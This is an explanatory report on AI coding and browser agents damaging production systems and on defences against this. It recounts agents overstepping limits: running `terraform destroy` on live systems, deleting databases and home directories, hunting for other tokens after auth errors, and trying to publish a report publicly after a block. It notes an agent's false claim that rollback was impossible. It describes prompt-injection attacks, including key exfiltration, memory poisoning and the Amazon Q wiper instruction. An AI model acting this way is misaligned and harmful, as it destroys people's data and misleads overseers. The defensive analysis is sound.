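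The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually anyway. According to The Stack, Masad said that Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click.

### Two projects in one cloud account

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. The platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev, the engineer responsible, gave a detailed account and took the blame.

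That evening, Grigorev was working on a different website from the course platform. The task was to move it to AWS using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list.

The course platform already had a Terraform setup. Claude Code advised Grigorev to keep the new website separate, but Grigorev put both in the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The deletion followed from a series of steps that each looked sensible:

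1. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to create new ones.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but Terraform had already made some duplicates. Grigorev asked the agent to find and delete only those.
3. While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the two sets of resources.
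4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent reported that it couldn't finish the cleanup the way it had been doing it, and that `terraform destroy` would be simpler. Grigorev thought this logical, since Terraform had created the duplicates, and let it run.

The command removed the database, the network and the servers, along with the automatic backups. Fortune blamed a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the live systems were lost because the agent later ran the command with an older state file. With the newer file, it would probably have deleted only the duplicates.

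Grigorev paid for faster support from AWS, whose staff found a backup that was invisible to customers. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, recovering 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. Without that backup, the records of older courses would have been permanently lost.

A separate cloud account for the new website, with its own credentials, would have kept the course platform out of the agent's reach. Splitting the Terraform setup, as the agent had suggested, would have made the accident less likely, but with credentials for the whole account, the agent could still have deleted both projects. Grigorev has since stopped agents from running Terraform commands, and was considering separate AWS accounts for development and production on the new site.

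The website migration went wrong for much the same reason as a failed staging setup, although it wasn't a test in the usual sense and Grigorev was watching as it happened. Grigorev believed that the cleanup would affect only some new, disposable resources, but nothing in the cloud account restricted it to them.

### From an obstacle to a destructive command

In each of these incidents, an agent meets an obstacle, looks for a way round it, obtains access that works, and makes a call it can't undo.

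| Incident | Obstacle | Way round | Access used | Destructive call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Credential mismatch in staging | Delete a volume | Account-wide token from an unrelated file | One request to Railway |
| Replit | Queries that returned nothing | Run commands on the database | The app's only database, already connected | Deletion of live records |
| DataTalks.Club | Cleanup that the agent could not finish | Let Terraform delete the duplicates | Existing AWS access and an old state file | `terraform destroy` |

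Only the PocketOS incident fits the whole sequence neatly. The Replit agent did not need to search for a credential. The DataTalks.Club agent used access it already had, though it acquired a list of targets during its work. A rule against searching for credentials would have helped PocketOS but not the other two.

In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, much as in the first half of the PocketOS story, an agent hit an authentication error and searched for other tokens. Looking for another route after a failure can also lead to a leak. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt. If the report had been published, Anthropic could have taken down the page but not any copies other people had made.

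The early steps give little sign of danger. An agent may read settings files and unpack archives many times a day without harm. Even the last command can look ordinary, because `terraform destroy` is the normal way to remove a test system. Whether it deletes live systems depends on the contents of Terraform's state file, which aren't visible in the command itself.

Some deletions followed this sequence, but these cases can't show how often an obstacle leads to a deletion, because news stories don't cover the times an agent meets an error and asks for help.

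### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. The agent listed its failings, including "I guessed instead of verifying", and said it had broken every principle it was given. Crane presented the reply as the agent's testimony, and it featured heavily in the news coverage.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that systems like this model produce words from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation. When the model wrote its reply, that conversation included the deletion of a database and a question from an unhappy user, and an apology is a likely response to both. The model could not look up its reasons, because the harness does not keep a separate record of them.

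The agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation fits the known facts and might be correct. But the evidence for what happened is the request, the token and the volume number, and these would be the same if the agent had given a different explanation or none.

The agent also confessed to breaking a system rule that it hadn't broken as written. The rule it quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. The people who wrote the rule would no doubt still have objected to the deletion.

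The Replit incident is a better test because Lemkin could check what the agent said. The agent wrongly said that no rollback was possible, which SaaStr says nearly prevented the recovery. SaaStr called this deception, but its own account suggests a simpler explanation, that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about rollbacks. Either way, anyone who believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed.

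Before an agent in Claude Code acts, an automated check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the check to allow something dangerous.

### Cyera's count of 188 cases

A few well-documented disasters can't show how common such damage is. Cyera, which sells data security, tried to count the public cases. Its paper *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reports 188 in which an AI system harmed a company's production systems with no attacker involved.

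Cyera's researchers started with 7,246 publicly reported incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They took these from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's tracker, the security press, AI safety research and posts by practitioners. They cleaned and grouped the records with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases they considered relevant to businesses, including the 188.

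Deletions of data or code were the largest group, making up 65 (47%) of the 137 cases with what Cyera calls real-world damage. According to Halamish and Tokarev, in almost all of these deletions a coding agent could run commands or change a code repository, and did not need confirmation before running a destructive command. The other 72 cases were service disruptions, hidden errors in data and financial losses.

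The report sorts its incidents into three categories with 59, 22 and 137 cases. Their total of 218 matches neither the 188 nor the 344, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. Figures for the types of damage also differ between the text and the accompanying chart, such as financial harm, with 19 cases in the text and 10 in the chart.

Some of the examples have little to do with agents near production. They include robotaxis that stopped in traffic, and a customer-service chatbot whose records were exposed through what Cyera itself describes as a badly configured database or interface. The report also treats the disputed account of Amazon's outage as fact. In a longer version, published about a month after Crane and Railway announced the recovery, Halamish and Tokarev say that PocketOS lost some data permanently. A count built from public reports will repeat some of their mistakes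 unless someone checks each case with the people involved.

Cyera acknowledges that its 188 cases probably leave out quiet failures, because its sources favour dramatic, public incidents. A company that notices an exposed password and replaces it has little reason to tell anyone. But Cyera also chose which cases were relevant and has a commercial interest in the problem looking large, which could inflate the total. The cases are reasonable evidence that agents can cause this kind of damage without an attacker, and that deletion is a common form of it in public reports.

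Cyera would need two more figures to calculate a rate from its cases: how many agents were working in production systems over the same period, and how many tasks they completed without harm. Without a rate, the trend is also hard to interpret. Cyera found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which it attributes to companies letting agents act with less supervision. That may be right, but the number of cases would also have risen if many more companies had started using agents, or if journalists and developers had become more interested in reporting agents' failures.

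## Agents in logged-in browsers and on developers' own machines

The PocketOS agent had to find a token before it could delete anything. An agent in a logged-in browser can skip that step, because it already has the user's session. On a developer's laptop, tokens and passwords often sit in files or settings that any program the developer starts can read.

### What Chrome's auto-connect shares

Google's Chrome DevTools for agents lets a coding agent inspect and control the Chrome browser. The agent can work in a sandboxed browser with no logged-in accounts. Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* explains how to attach the agent to the user's own running browser instead.

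The agent then has access to the user's open tabs, extensions and half-finished work on websites. It can also read all the data in the browser profile, where Chrome keeps one user's logins, settings and saved data. This includes cookies as well as local and session storage, where websites keep data such as preferences and sometimes login tokens.

In one of Google's examples, a company's staging dashboard is behind single sign-on, which lets one login open many of the company's services. An agent in a fresh browser couldn't get past the login page. With auto-connect, the user signs in and then asks the agent why a label doesn't appear when the mouse moves over Friday's point on a chart. The agent finds the right tab and inspects the chart.

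Users are unlikely to grant this access by accident. They need Chrome 144 or later and have to take three steps:

1. Turn on remote debugging in Chrome.
2. Add the auto-connect option to the agent's configuration.
3. Click "Allow" when Chrome asks for permission to start the session.

That click gives the agent far more access than the task needs. The agent only has to read one page to investigate the chart, but Google's instructions don't mention a further prompt for each website or action. If the Fernhill engineer is also logged in to the cloud provider's control panel, the agent can use that too, unless its own harness requires approval first.

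Google tells users to connect only agents they trust. It says the connecting program runs on the user's computer and doesn't send browser data to Google. But the harness sends the browser data the agent reads to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers.

### Browser profiles compared with API keys

An API key is a credential that lets a program use a service without going through its web pages. It usually covers one service, and whoever creates it can often choose what it permits. A browser profile gives access to every service the user is logged in to, with all the user's permissions.

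| | API key for Fernhill's staging database | Fernhill engineer's browser profile |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | One | Email, code repository, cloud control panel and any other logged-in site |
| Scope | Set when someone creates the key | The engineer's full permissions on each site |
| Way to withdraw access | Delete the key | Disconnect the agent, and end every session if it may have copied the cookies |
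| Name in the service's logs | Often the key's own | The engineer's |

The profile can also give an agent access to services where the engineer isn't logged in. Many websites send password-reset links by email, so an agent that can read the engineer's inbox could request a link and open it.

Keys can also grant too much access, as PocketOS's did, but that key worked only at Railway. The browser was the safer route in that case, because Railway let customers undo deletions made through its web dashboard. Some websites also require the password again before a sensitive change, which can stop an agent that has only a logged-in session.

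*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to how browser agents get their permissions. When an outside app wants to use someone's account through OAuth, a common system for granting such access, its developer chooses from a list of permissions, called scopes, that the service has defined. Nobody chooses scopes for a browser agent. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent can do whatever the logged-in session allows.

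### Why the logs may show only the user

When an agent clicks in an engineer's browser, the website receives the engineer's cookie and usual network address, so its log records the clicks as the engineer's. There may be no way to tell from the website's side whether the engineer or the agent decided to click.

The same thing can happen with a command-line login. Smith (2026), in *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials*, describes an engineer doing design work with an agent on a work laptop. The agent needed details of the company's AWS environment, so it used the engineer's existing login from AWS's command-line tool. The anecdote comes from HYPR, a security company that sells a product for this problem, but the mechanism is ordinary. AWS would attribute the agent's requests to the identity behind the login.

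Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that agents built in business software, such as customer databases and project trackers, often run on employees' credentials and bypass the controls that companies use to manage devices and identities.

After an accident, a company may have to compare the service's log with the agent's record of its commands. That record may exist only on the engineer's laptop, where the agent could have deleted it. The agent's actions would be easier to trace if it had its own account.

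### What a laptop contains

On most computers, a user's home directory contains documents, projects, application settings and saved logins. An agent that runs without a sandbox under the user's account can usually read, change and delete nearly all of it.

Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* lists the secrets that malware prompted victims' own agents to search for on developers' machines. These secrets included settings files, tokens for publishing code, cloud credentials and SSH keys (files that let their holder log in to a server or code repository, often without typing a password). An agent doing ordinary work on such a machine can reach these files too.

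Passwords in environment variables are easier still to read, because one short command prints them all.

A single deletion can destroy both the user's work and the means of logging in. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a case in which Claude Code ran a command to delete three project folders, but the command ended with `~/`, the user's home directory. The developer lost documents, family photos and years of projects. The deletion also removed the Mac's keychain, where applications store passwords, so Claude Code could no longer connect to its servers. Docker has an interest in such stories because it sells software for isolating programs, but the command would do the damage Docker describes.

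### The 48,000-file deletion

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on a Windows computer in 103 seconds. Antipov (2026) gives the most detailed account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, on the Russian security site SecurityLab.

The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. But the mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that make one folder appear inside another.

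Suppose the mirror has a folder called "prices" that is really a junction, a link to the "prices" folder in the live project. A careful script would remove the link without touching the live folder. According to the developer, the agent's script followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to. A safety rule that only checked folder names might have missed this, because each file would have appeared to be inside the mirror.

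The script logged 55,550 deleted files. According to the developer, 7,332 of them were in the old mirror and the other 48,218 were in the live project. The deletion also damaged the project's local version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. The script had finished by the time the agent reported that it had broken something.

All of this rests on one person's account. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* says the deletion "allegedly" happened and notes that the Reddit post is no longer available. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the job as rebuilding a testing environment and presents the deletion as fact, but it only summarises TechRadar. Antipov found no independent confirmation of the scale of the loss. The explanation is plausible because following a link by mistake is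 a familiar bug in deletion scripts. The exact number, however, depends on the developer's reading of the log.

A person could have written the same faulty script, but the agent wrote it in the middle of a task and immediately ran it on files that had no current backup. An engineer who tested it on a small folder containing a junction would probably have caught the mistake.

Several other reports involve a deletion that reached the wrong place:

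- Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup.
- Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes another loss to a clash between variables.
- In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports losing about 240 GB after mapping several Windows folders to a second drive.

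### The exposed-passwords report

Agents can also do harm by reading data. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *'I leaked secrets'* (TechRadar, November) that an AI coding assistant had exposed live passwords during a routine code review. The assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the variables on the computer. Udinmwen also reported that it repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, exposing production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system.

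This report has weaker support than the report of the file deletion. TechRadar tagged the article with the names of NordLayer, a security company, and its product AI Scout, which suggests that the vendor supplied the story. There seems to be no independent confirmation. The headline relies partly on the assistant's statement that it leaked the secrets, but agents' accounts of their own actions are poor evidence.

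The behaviour is believable, since Goel's test agent also looked for secrets in environment variables. But "leaked" can mean different things. Once a command prints a password, the harness normally sends it to the model provider and may save it in a transcript. The company should probably replace the password then, even if no attacker sees it.

A first-hand account on the security blog ironPeak shows how a secret can spread without anyone noticing. The author had approved commands containing database passwords and API keys. The coding agent saved those commands in a local settings file, which the author later committed to a repository along with the code.

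SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* summarises research by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets. GitGuardian counted about 28.65 million secrets leaked on public GitHub in 2025, up 34% from 2024. Code changes co-written by AI assistants were twice as likely to contain a secret. The assistants may not have caused the difference, because people may use them more for new projects or for code that needs many keys.

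Agents can also leak private information through screenshots, especially when they can see internal web pages. Glow's *PixelLeak* (2026) reports more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on public GitHub pages. Developers had asked agents to summarise their changes and attach screenshots for review, and the agents posted the images publicly. Glow is also a security vendor, but outsiders can at least check public images.

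### Separate profiles and remote browsers

The simplest way to limit a browser agent is to give it a browser with nothing valuable in it. In the setup that iximiuz Labs' *Coding Agent with Browser Access* describes, the agent runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the developer can delete afterwards. It controls a separate Chrome window on the developer's laptop, with its own empty profile. The agent cannot reach the developer's main profile, which holds their email, banking and cloud sessions.

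iximiuz Labs starts Claude Code in this setup with its permission prompts turned off. That makes the agent faster to work with, but safety then depends on how well the developer has separated the two environments. The throwaway browser still runs on the laptop, so it can probably open any internal website that the laptop's network connection can reach.

An empty profile is also less convenient than auto-connect, because someone has to log in again if the Fernhill agent needs the staging dashboard. If the engineer uses single sign-on, the new profile may then hold a session that opens the company's other services without another password, which would undo much of the benefit of an empty profile. A test account that can only open the staging dashboard would solve this problem.

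A remote browser runs on another computer, often in a cloud provider's data centre, so the agent can't use the files, saved cookies or network connection of the user's laptop. But if the user logs in to a website in the remote browser, the agent can use that session just as it could on the laptop. OpenAI's Operator worked in a remote browser. Meng and colleagues describe an attack in which hidden instructions on a public web page got Operator to copy a private email address from the user's logged-in Hacker News account.

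### Rules on websites and actions

Browser makers and AI companies also restrict which websites an agent can use. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that users in the 2025 pilot of Anthropic's browser extension could limit the agent to particular sites and had to confirm high-risk actions such as purchases. Anthropic blocked some categories of site, including financial services.

Google's agent in Chrome has a similar limit called Agent Origin Sets. According to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*, each task has one list of sites the agent can only read and another of sites where it can also act. A new site must pass a separate check before being added to either list.

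This would stop an agent from moving from the staging dashboard to the engineer's email. It would be less useful inside Fernhill's cloud control panel, where the staging and live databases appear on the same website. A site-level rule that allows the agent to restart a test server there would also allow it to delete a live database.

Google also uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which it says checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives a description of the action but none of the web page's unfiltered content, so a hidden instruction on the page can't reach it directly. After repeated vetoes, the agent can hand control back to the user. Google Cloud describes the same combination of critic and site limits in auto browse, the Chrome feature that carries out tasks for users.

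Anthropic's extension, generally released in August 2026, has a comparable check. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says the extension blocks an action that doesn't match the user's request. Both checks can distinguish between actions more finely than a list of sites can, but they may sometimes be wrong.

### How ceLLMate enforces rules on actions

*ceLLMate*, by researchers at UC San Diego and the company AI Sequrity, tries to combine detailed rules with fixed enforcement. This is difficult because a browser agent's basic actions have no stable meaning. A click at the same point on the screen might open an email or delete it, depending on the page. Blocking only one route to a page also works poorly. When Meng and colleagues stopped an agent from going directly to Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

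Their solution is to check the message the browser sends to the website after a click. On GitLab, a code-hosting service, adding an SSH key always produces a particular kind of request to a particular address, however the agent found the button. *ceLLMate* uses such requests as follows:

1. A website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which gives each security-relevant request a name, such as "PlaceOrder".
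2. The developers or a trusted administrator write policies that allow or forbid the named actions. Some have conditions, such as a maximum price.
3. The user describes a task. A language model chooses the relevant websites and the smallest set of policies that will do the job. It sees the task and the policy descriptions, but no web pages.
4. The user reviews the policies and confirms them.
5. A browser extension intercepts each request and blocks any that the policies don't allow.

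A policy can also limit how many actions an agent takes. Meng and colleagues point out that an agent with a $50 limit could place two orders of $49 each, so a stricter policy would allow only one order.

For Fernhill, a policy could let the agent view charts on the control panel but not delete databases. If the agent needed to delete a staging database, the policy would also have to check the database's ID in the request.

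Meng and colleagues tested how well three models chose policies for 209 shopping, travel and code-hosting tasks. The models chose exactly the right set in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and type of task. They did worse when they also had to fill in a value such as a price limit, getting everything right in 81% to 97% of 32 shopping tasks. Some mistakes would only stop the agent from finishing its job, but others gave it permissions it didn't need. The user is supposed to catch these mistakes when confirming the policies.

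To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker had taken complete control of the agent. They wrote 12 scripts that tried to steal access tokens, delete projects or add an attacker's SSH key on GitLab, and ran them under policies that allowed only the actions needed to read and write issues. *ceLLMate* blocked all 12. Because each attack required a forbidden action, the test shows that the extension enforced its policies, but it can't show what share of real attacks the extension would stop. A hijacked agent with permission to comment could still post something harmful.

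A series of 11 page visits took 13.9 seconds without *ceLLMate* and between 14.9 and 16.0 seconds with it, a delay of 7% to 15% that grew with the size of the sitemap. The bigger drawback is the work of writing sitemaps and keeping them current. Meng and colleagues made one by hand for 51 GitLab functions, and most websites have no obvious reason to do the same until many agents use the system. The prototype also doesn't check WebSocket connections, which many sites use for live updates.

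*ceLLMate* assumes the agent can only click, type and move between pages, and can't use developer tools or change browser settings. Auto-connect breaks this assumption by giving the agent Chrome's developer tools. A company that wanted both would need stronger enforcement, perhaps inside the browser or on the network.

### Measured attack success rates

Anthropic has published several measurements of how often prompt injection succeeds against its agents. The table includes figures from its 2025 pilot, which Willison (2025) discussed, and from a February 2026 system card (a technical report on a model's abilities and risks) covered by VentureBeat. The results for Claude Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

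| Agent and test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 2025 browser pilot, 123 test cases, acting without confirmation | 23.6%, or 11.2% with added safeguards |
| February 2026, graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Same interface, by the 200th attempt | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Opus 5, 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 5, general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 |

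These tests differ too much for the figures to form a single trend. The February results show that the number of attempts matters a great deal. If every attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, more than 99% of targets would have been compromised within 25 attempts. The actual figure was still below 80% after 200, so some targets must have been much harder to attack than others.

Browser agents have nevertheless become much more resistant to attacks. Willison, a software developer, called the pilot's 11.2% attack success rate "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should let such an agent act alone. A year later, Anthropic reported that no attack in the evaluation it first built for the pilot had succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the extension's additional safeguards.

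However, newer models may easily resist an old set of attacks. Meng and colleagues raise this problem with another benchmark, whose fixed attacks rarely worked even on models from 2024 and 2025. A better test lets the attacker adapt. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 this way, giving an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment.

Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successful attacks would be consistent with a true success rate of about 2%. The scenarios aren't a random sample, and attackers will look for whatever the tests left out. Anthropic tells users in *Use Claude in Chrome safely* that the extension "still carries inherent risks".

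The tests also cover only attacks by outsiders. An agent that ignored every hidden instruction could still choose the live database from a list in Fernhill's control panel and delete it using the engineer's session.

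## When an outsider's text or code steers the agent

Unlike the accidents described so far, a compromise involves someone who is trying to harm the company. The attacker doesn't need a password, only a way to put text where the agent will read it or code where the agent's computer will run it. The agent then acts with the permissions it already has. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that such attacks require neither access to the model's internals nor an earlier break-in.

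An agent steered by an outsider may still pass permission checks, because its token is genuine. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions anyone has authorised.

An attacker also chooses the target, and at Fernhill would aim for the backups, which a careless agent might delete only by accident. The attacker can try again after a failure or send the same text to many companies at once.

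### How text becomes an instruction

A model receives the engineer's request, the harness's rules and the contents of files as one stream of text, and has to work out which parts to follow. Databases had a similar weakness, which let attackers run database commands by typing them into website forms. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. Language models have no equally reliable separation. Developers can mark some of the text as data, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have consistently got around such markings.

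*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sorts a coding agent's inputs by how far the harness should trust them. The developer's request, the system prompt and the developer's private settings are trusted. Repository files, command output and any project settings that a contributor can edit are untrusted. At Fernhill, untrusted text would include a clinic's support ticket, the documentation of a free software library, and an error message that includes text a patient typed.

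*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a real attack in which text hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read API keys and send them to an attacker's server. Claude Code asked for approval before running many network commands, but not the one used in this attack. In another attack, ChatGPT's Mac app saved an instruction from a document or web page to its memory, then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker. Closing the document would not have stopped this, because the instruction was already in the app's memory.

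Filters that look for malicious text catch only some of it. In Goel's small test, an agent followed instructions planted in repository files in nine of ten runs, and filtering reduced this to five of ten. The filter also added about 54 minutes of running time, because the agent kept retrying when it encountered filtered content.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, discusses a much larger test in which a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related tricks. The team adapted its attacks to each defence, and most defences failed more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Participants in a 500-person competition defeated all 12. Models have become more resistant since that test in October 2025, as Anthropic's browser results show,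 but a company still can't assume that every planted instruction will fail.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule for agents that may fall for a planted instruction. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** The agent processes untrusted input.
- **B:** The agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** The agent can change things or communicate with the outside world.

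If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously and, at a minimum, needs supervision by a person or another reliable check.

Meta uses the example of an email assistant to explain the rule. A spam message tells the assistant to collect the user's private emails and send them to a stranger. The theft succeeds only if the assistant can read the spam, access the inbox and send messages, so removing any one of these abilities stops it.

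Another of Meta's examples is a coding agent that works on an organisation's production systems. It keeps B and C because it has to reach those systems and change them. Meta removes A by filtering everything the agent reads according to who wrote it, and people review material that the filter wrongly blocks.

An agent's properties may also change partway through a session. It could start by searching the internet without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any planted instruction it had picked up online would still be in the conversation, but the agent could no longer send anything out.

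### Applying the rule to a staging agent

Suppose a Fernhill agent reproduces and fixes bugs in staging. It reads tickets from dental clinics (A). It uses the engineer's cloud token, which also opens the live database (B), even though its task concerns only staging. It can run commands and merge code (C). Fernhill could remove any one of the three.

| Property removed | What Fernhill would change | What could still go wrong |
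|---|---|---|
| A: untrusted input | The agent reads only requests and code written by Fernhill's engineers | Text from outsiders arrives in a software library or an error message |
| B: sensitive access | The agent gets a staging-only token, no network route to production and no power to merge | A hijacked agent wipes staging or publishes Fernhill's source code |
| C: change and communication | The agent only reads and suggests, and an engineer applies its changes | An engineer accepts a harmful suggestion |

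Removing A is difficult for a coding agent because nearly all software contains code and documentation written by strangers. Removing B completely may be impossible because Fernhill's source code is private. The company would have to decide that it could tolerate a leak of the code but not of patients' appointments. Removing C would take away much of the reason for using an agent.

*L3M* (2026) describes a way to keep the useful part of untrusted text. A separate agent with no files, credentials or network access reads a bug report and answers one fixed question about it. A program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply as "unclear". If the report hijacks the separate agent, the attacker can change which of the three words reaches the main agent, but can't send it instructions. The answer may still be wrong, and one word is often too little information to fix a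 bug.

The rule can also fail when several agents work together. One Fernhill agent might read tickets and write summaries for another that holds the cloud token. Each could have only two of the properties, yet a planted instruction could pass from the first to the second in a summary. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) proposes checking the agents as a group by mapping how text moves between them. The check flags any agent that can change things if both untrusted text and private data can reach it.

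The main criticism of the rule is that an agent with A and C, untrusted input and the power to change things, can do harm without any private data. For example, an attacker could use the staging agent in the table's second row to wipe staging. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "Safe". Meta has since changed the labels. Willison at first praised the rule for covering harmful changes as well as data theft, but he raised this objection in a later addition to his post, quoted in a discussion of *New prompt injection papers*. He added that making an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

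Meta says the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent that read only text from its own engineers would satisfy the rule even with full access to production, and it could still delete the live database by mistake, as the PocketOS agent did.

### The altered Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, an outsider planted an instruction in the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. The outsider got in through a GitHub token with overly broad permissions in the project's build configuration. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the outsider first submitted a proposed change to the extension's public repository on 13 July. Four days later, Amazon released version 1.84.0, which contained the instruction.

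The instruction told the AI assistant to wipe the user's files and delete their cloud resources. On each machine, the assistant could have reached whatever the developer's account could delete and anything in AWS that the developer's saved login permitted. Developers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, but that figure covers all versions since its launch.

No customer is known to have lost anything. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says a syntax error stopped the malicious code from executing. Wiz's *CodeBreach*, a report by a cloud security company, says the code did execute on users' machines but failed because of a typo. The public vulnerability record on stack.watch's *Amazon Q Developer VS Code Extension Code Injection in v1.84.0* (2025) says the added code ran when the extension started but the error prevented it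 from calling the agent, which largely reconciles the two accounts.

The person responsible told 404 Media (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*) that they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater", could have done much more damage, and had made the instruction defective on purpose. Whether or not the defect was deliberate, Amazon released the instruction without noticing it.

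The code the attacker added was already running on developers' machines, so it could presumably have deleted files without an agent. Using the agent saved the attacker from writing a program to find the important files and cloud accounts on each machine. The s1ngularity malware similarly used its victims' agents to search for secrets.

AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a later flaw in the software behind Amazon Q's editor plug-ins. If a user opened a malicious project and said they trusted it, commands in its configuration files could run automatically. An attacker could have exploited this without altering the plug-ins.

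### The Codex token flaw

OpenAI's Codex can run coding tasks in the cloud. For each task, it copies a repository into a container, a partly isolated environment for running programs, and uses a short-lived GitHub token to work with the code. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) reported on 30 March that researchers at the security company BeyondTrust had found a way to steal that token.

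When Codex prepared the container, it didn't properly check the names of branches, which are parallel versions of the code in a repository. Someone who could create a branch in a shared repository could therefore run commands in other users' containers.

A stolen token gave an attacker access to whatever the user had allowed Codex to reach on GitHub. At companies that had granted broad permissions, this could include many private repositories and automated workflows. The researchers also reproduced the attack through Codex's command-line tool and editor plug-ins, using credentials stored on the user's machine.

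The researchers demonstrated token theft in their own tests, including an automated attack on several users of one repository. Neither SiliconANGLE nor SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* reports that anyone used the flaw against real customers. BeyondTrust told OpenAI about the flaw in late December 2025, and OpenAI fixed it before the public disclosure. OpenAI also reduced the scope and lifetime of the tokens. They were already short-lived, which offered some protection, but SecurityWeek notes that an automated attack could conceivably have stolen and used a token before it expired.

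The commands ran while Codex was setting up its container, so this was not prompt injection. Codex would have been just as exposed even if its model had ignored every planted instruction. Programs of all kinds have had this type of bug for decades.

### How pipelines amplify an agent's privileges

The Amazon Q attacker could at first only propose changes, but gained the ability to alter the extension itself through the build pipeline. In a bulletin about CodeBuild, its build service, AWS (2025) explains that a pipeline runs the code people contribute, so their code has "access to anything the build environment has access to". In the Amazon Q case, the environment contained a token that could write to the repository.

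An agent can gain privileges from a pipeline in much the same way:

1. The agent changes a file, such as a test, a list of software libraries or the pipeline's own instructions.
2. The change reaches the repository, and the pipeline starts on another machine.
3. That machine runs the changed file with the pipeline's credentials.
4. If the pipeline also deploys software, the result reaches production.

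Suppose a hijacked Fernhill agent has only a staging token and works inside a sandbox, so it can't open the live database itself. But if it edits a test, and the pipeline runs that test on a machine that holds the production password, the test can open the database. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that the work an agent hands back may include workflow files that run the next time someone uploads code, even if nobody has reviewed them.

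An agent may be able to do damage without deploying anything. Goel notes that pipeline logs sometimes contain tokens, which an agent with log access can read. In Goel's test of such access, pipeline scripts leaked secrets in all ten runs. In another ten runs, a policy check examined what the agent was trying to run. No secrets leaked, and the agent still completed its task every time. These runs were also shorter, because the agent made fewer exploratory tool calls. The scenarios were simple and invented, and real pipelines would be harder to police because they often need broad access for good reasons.

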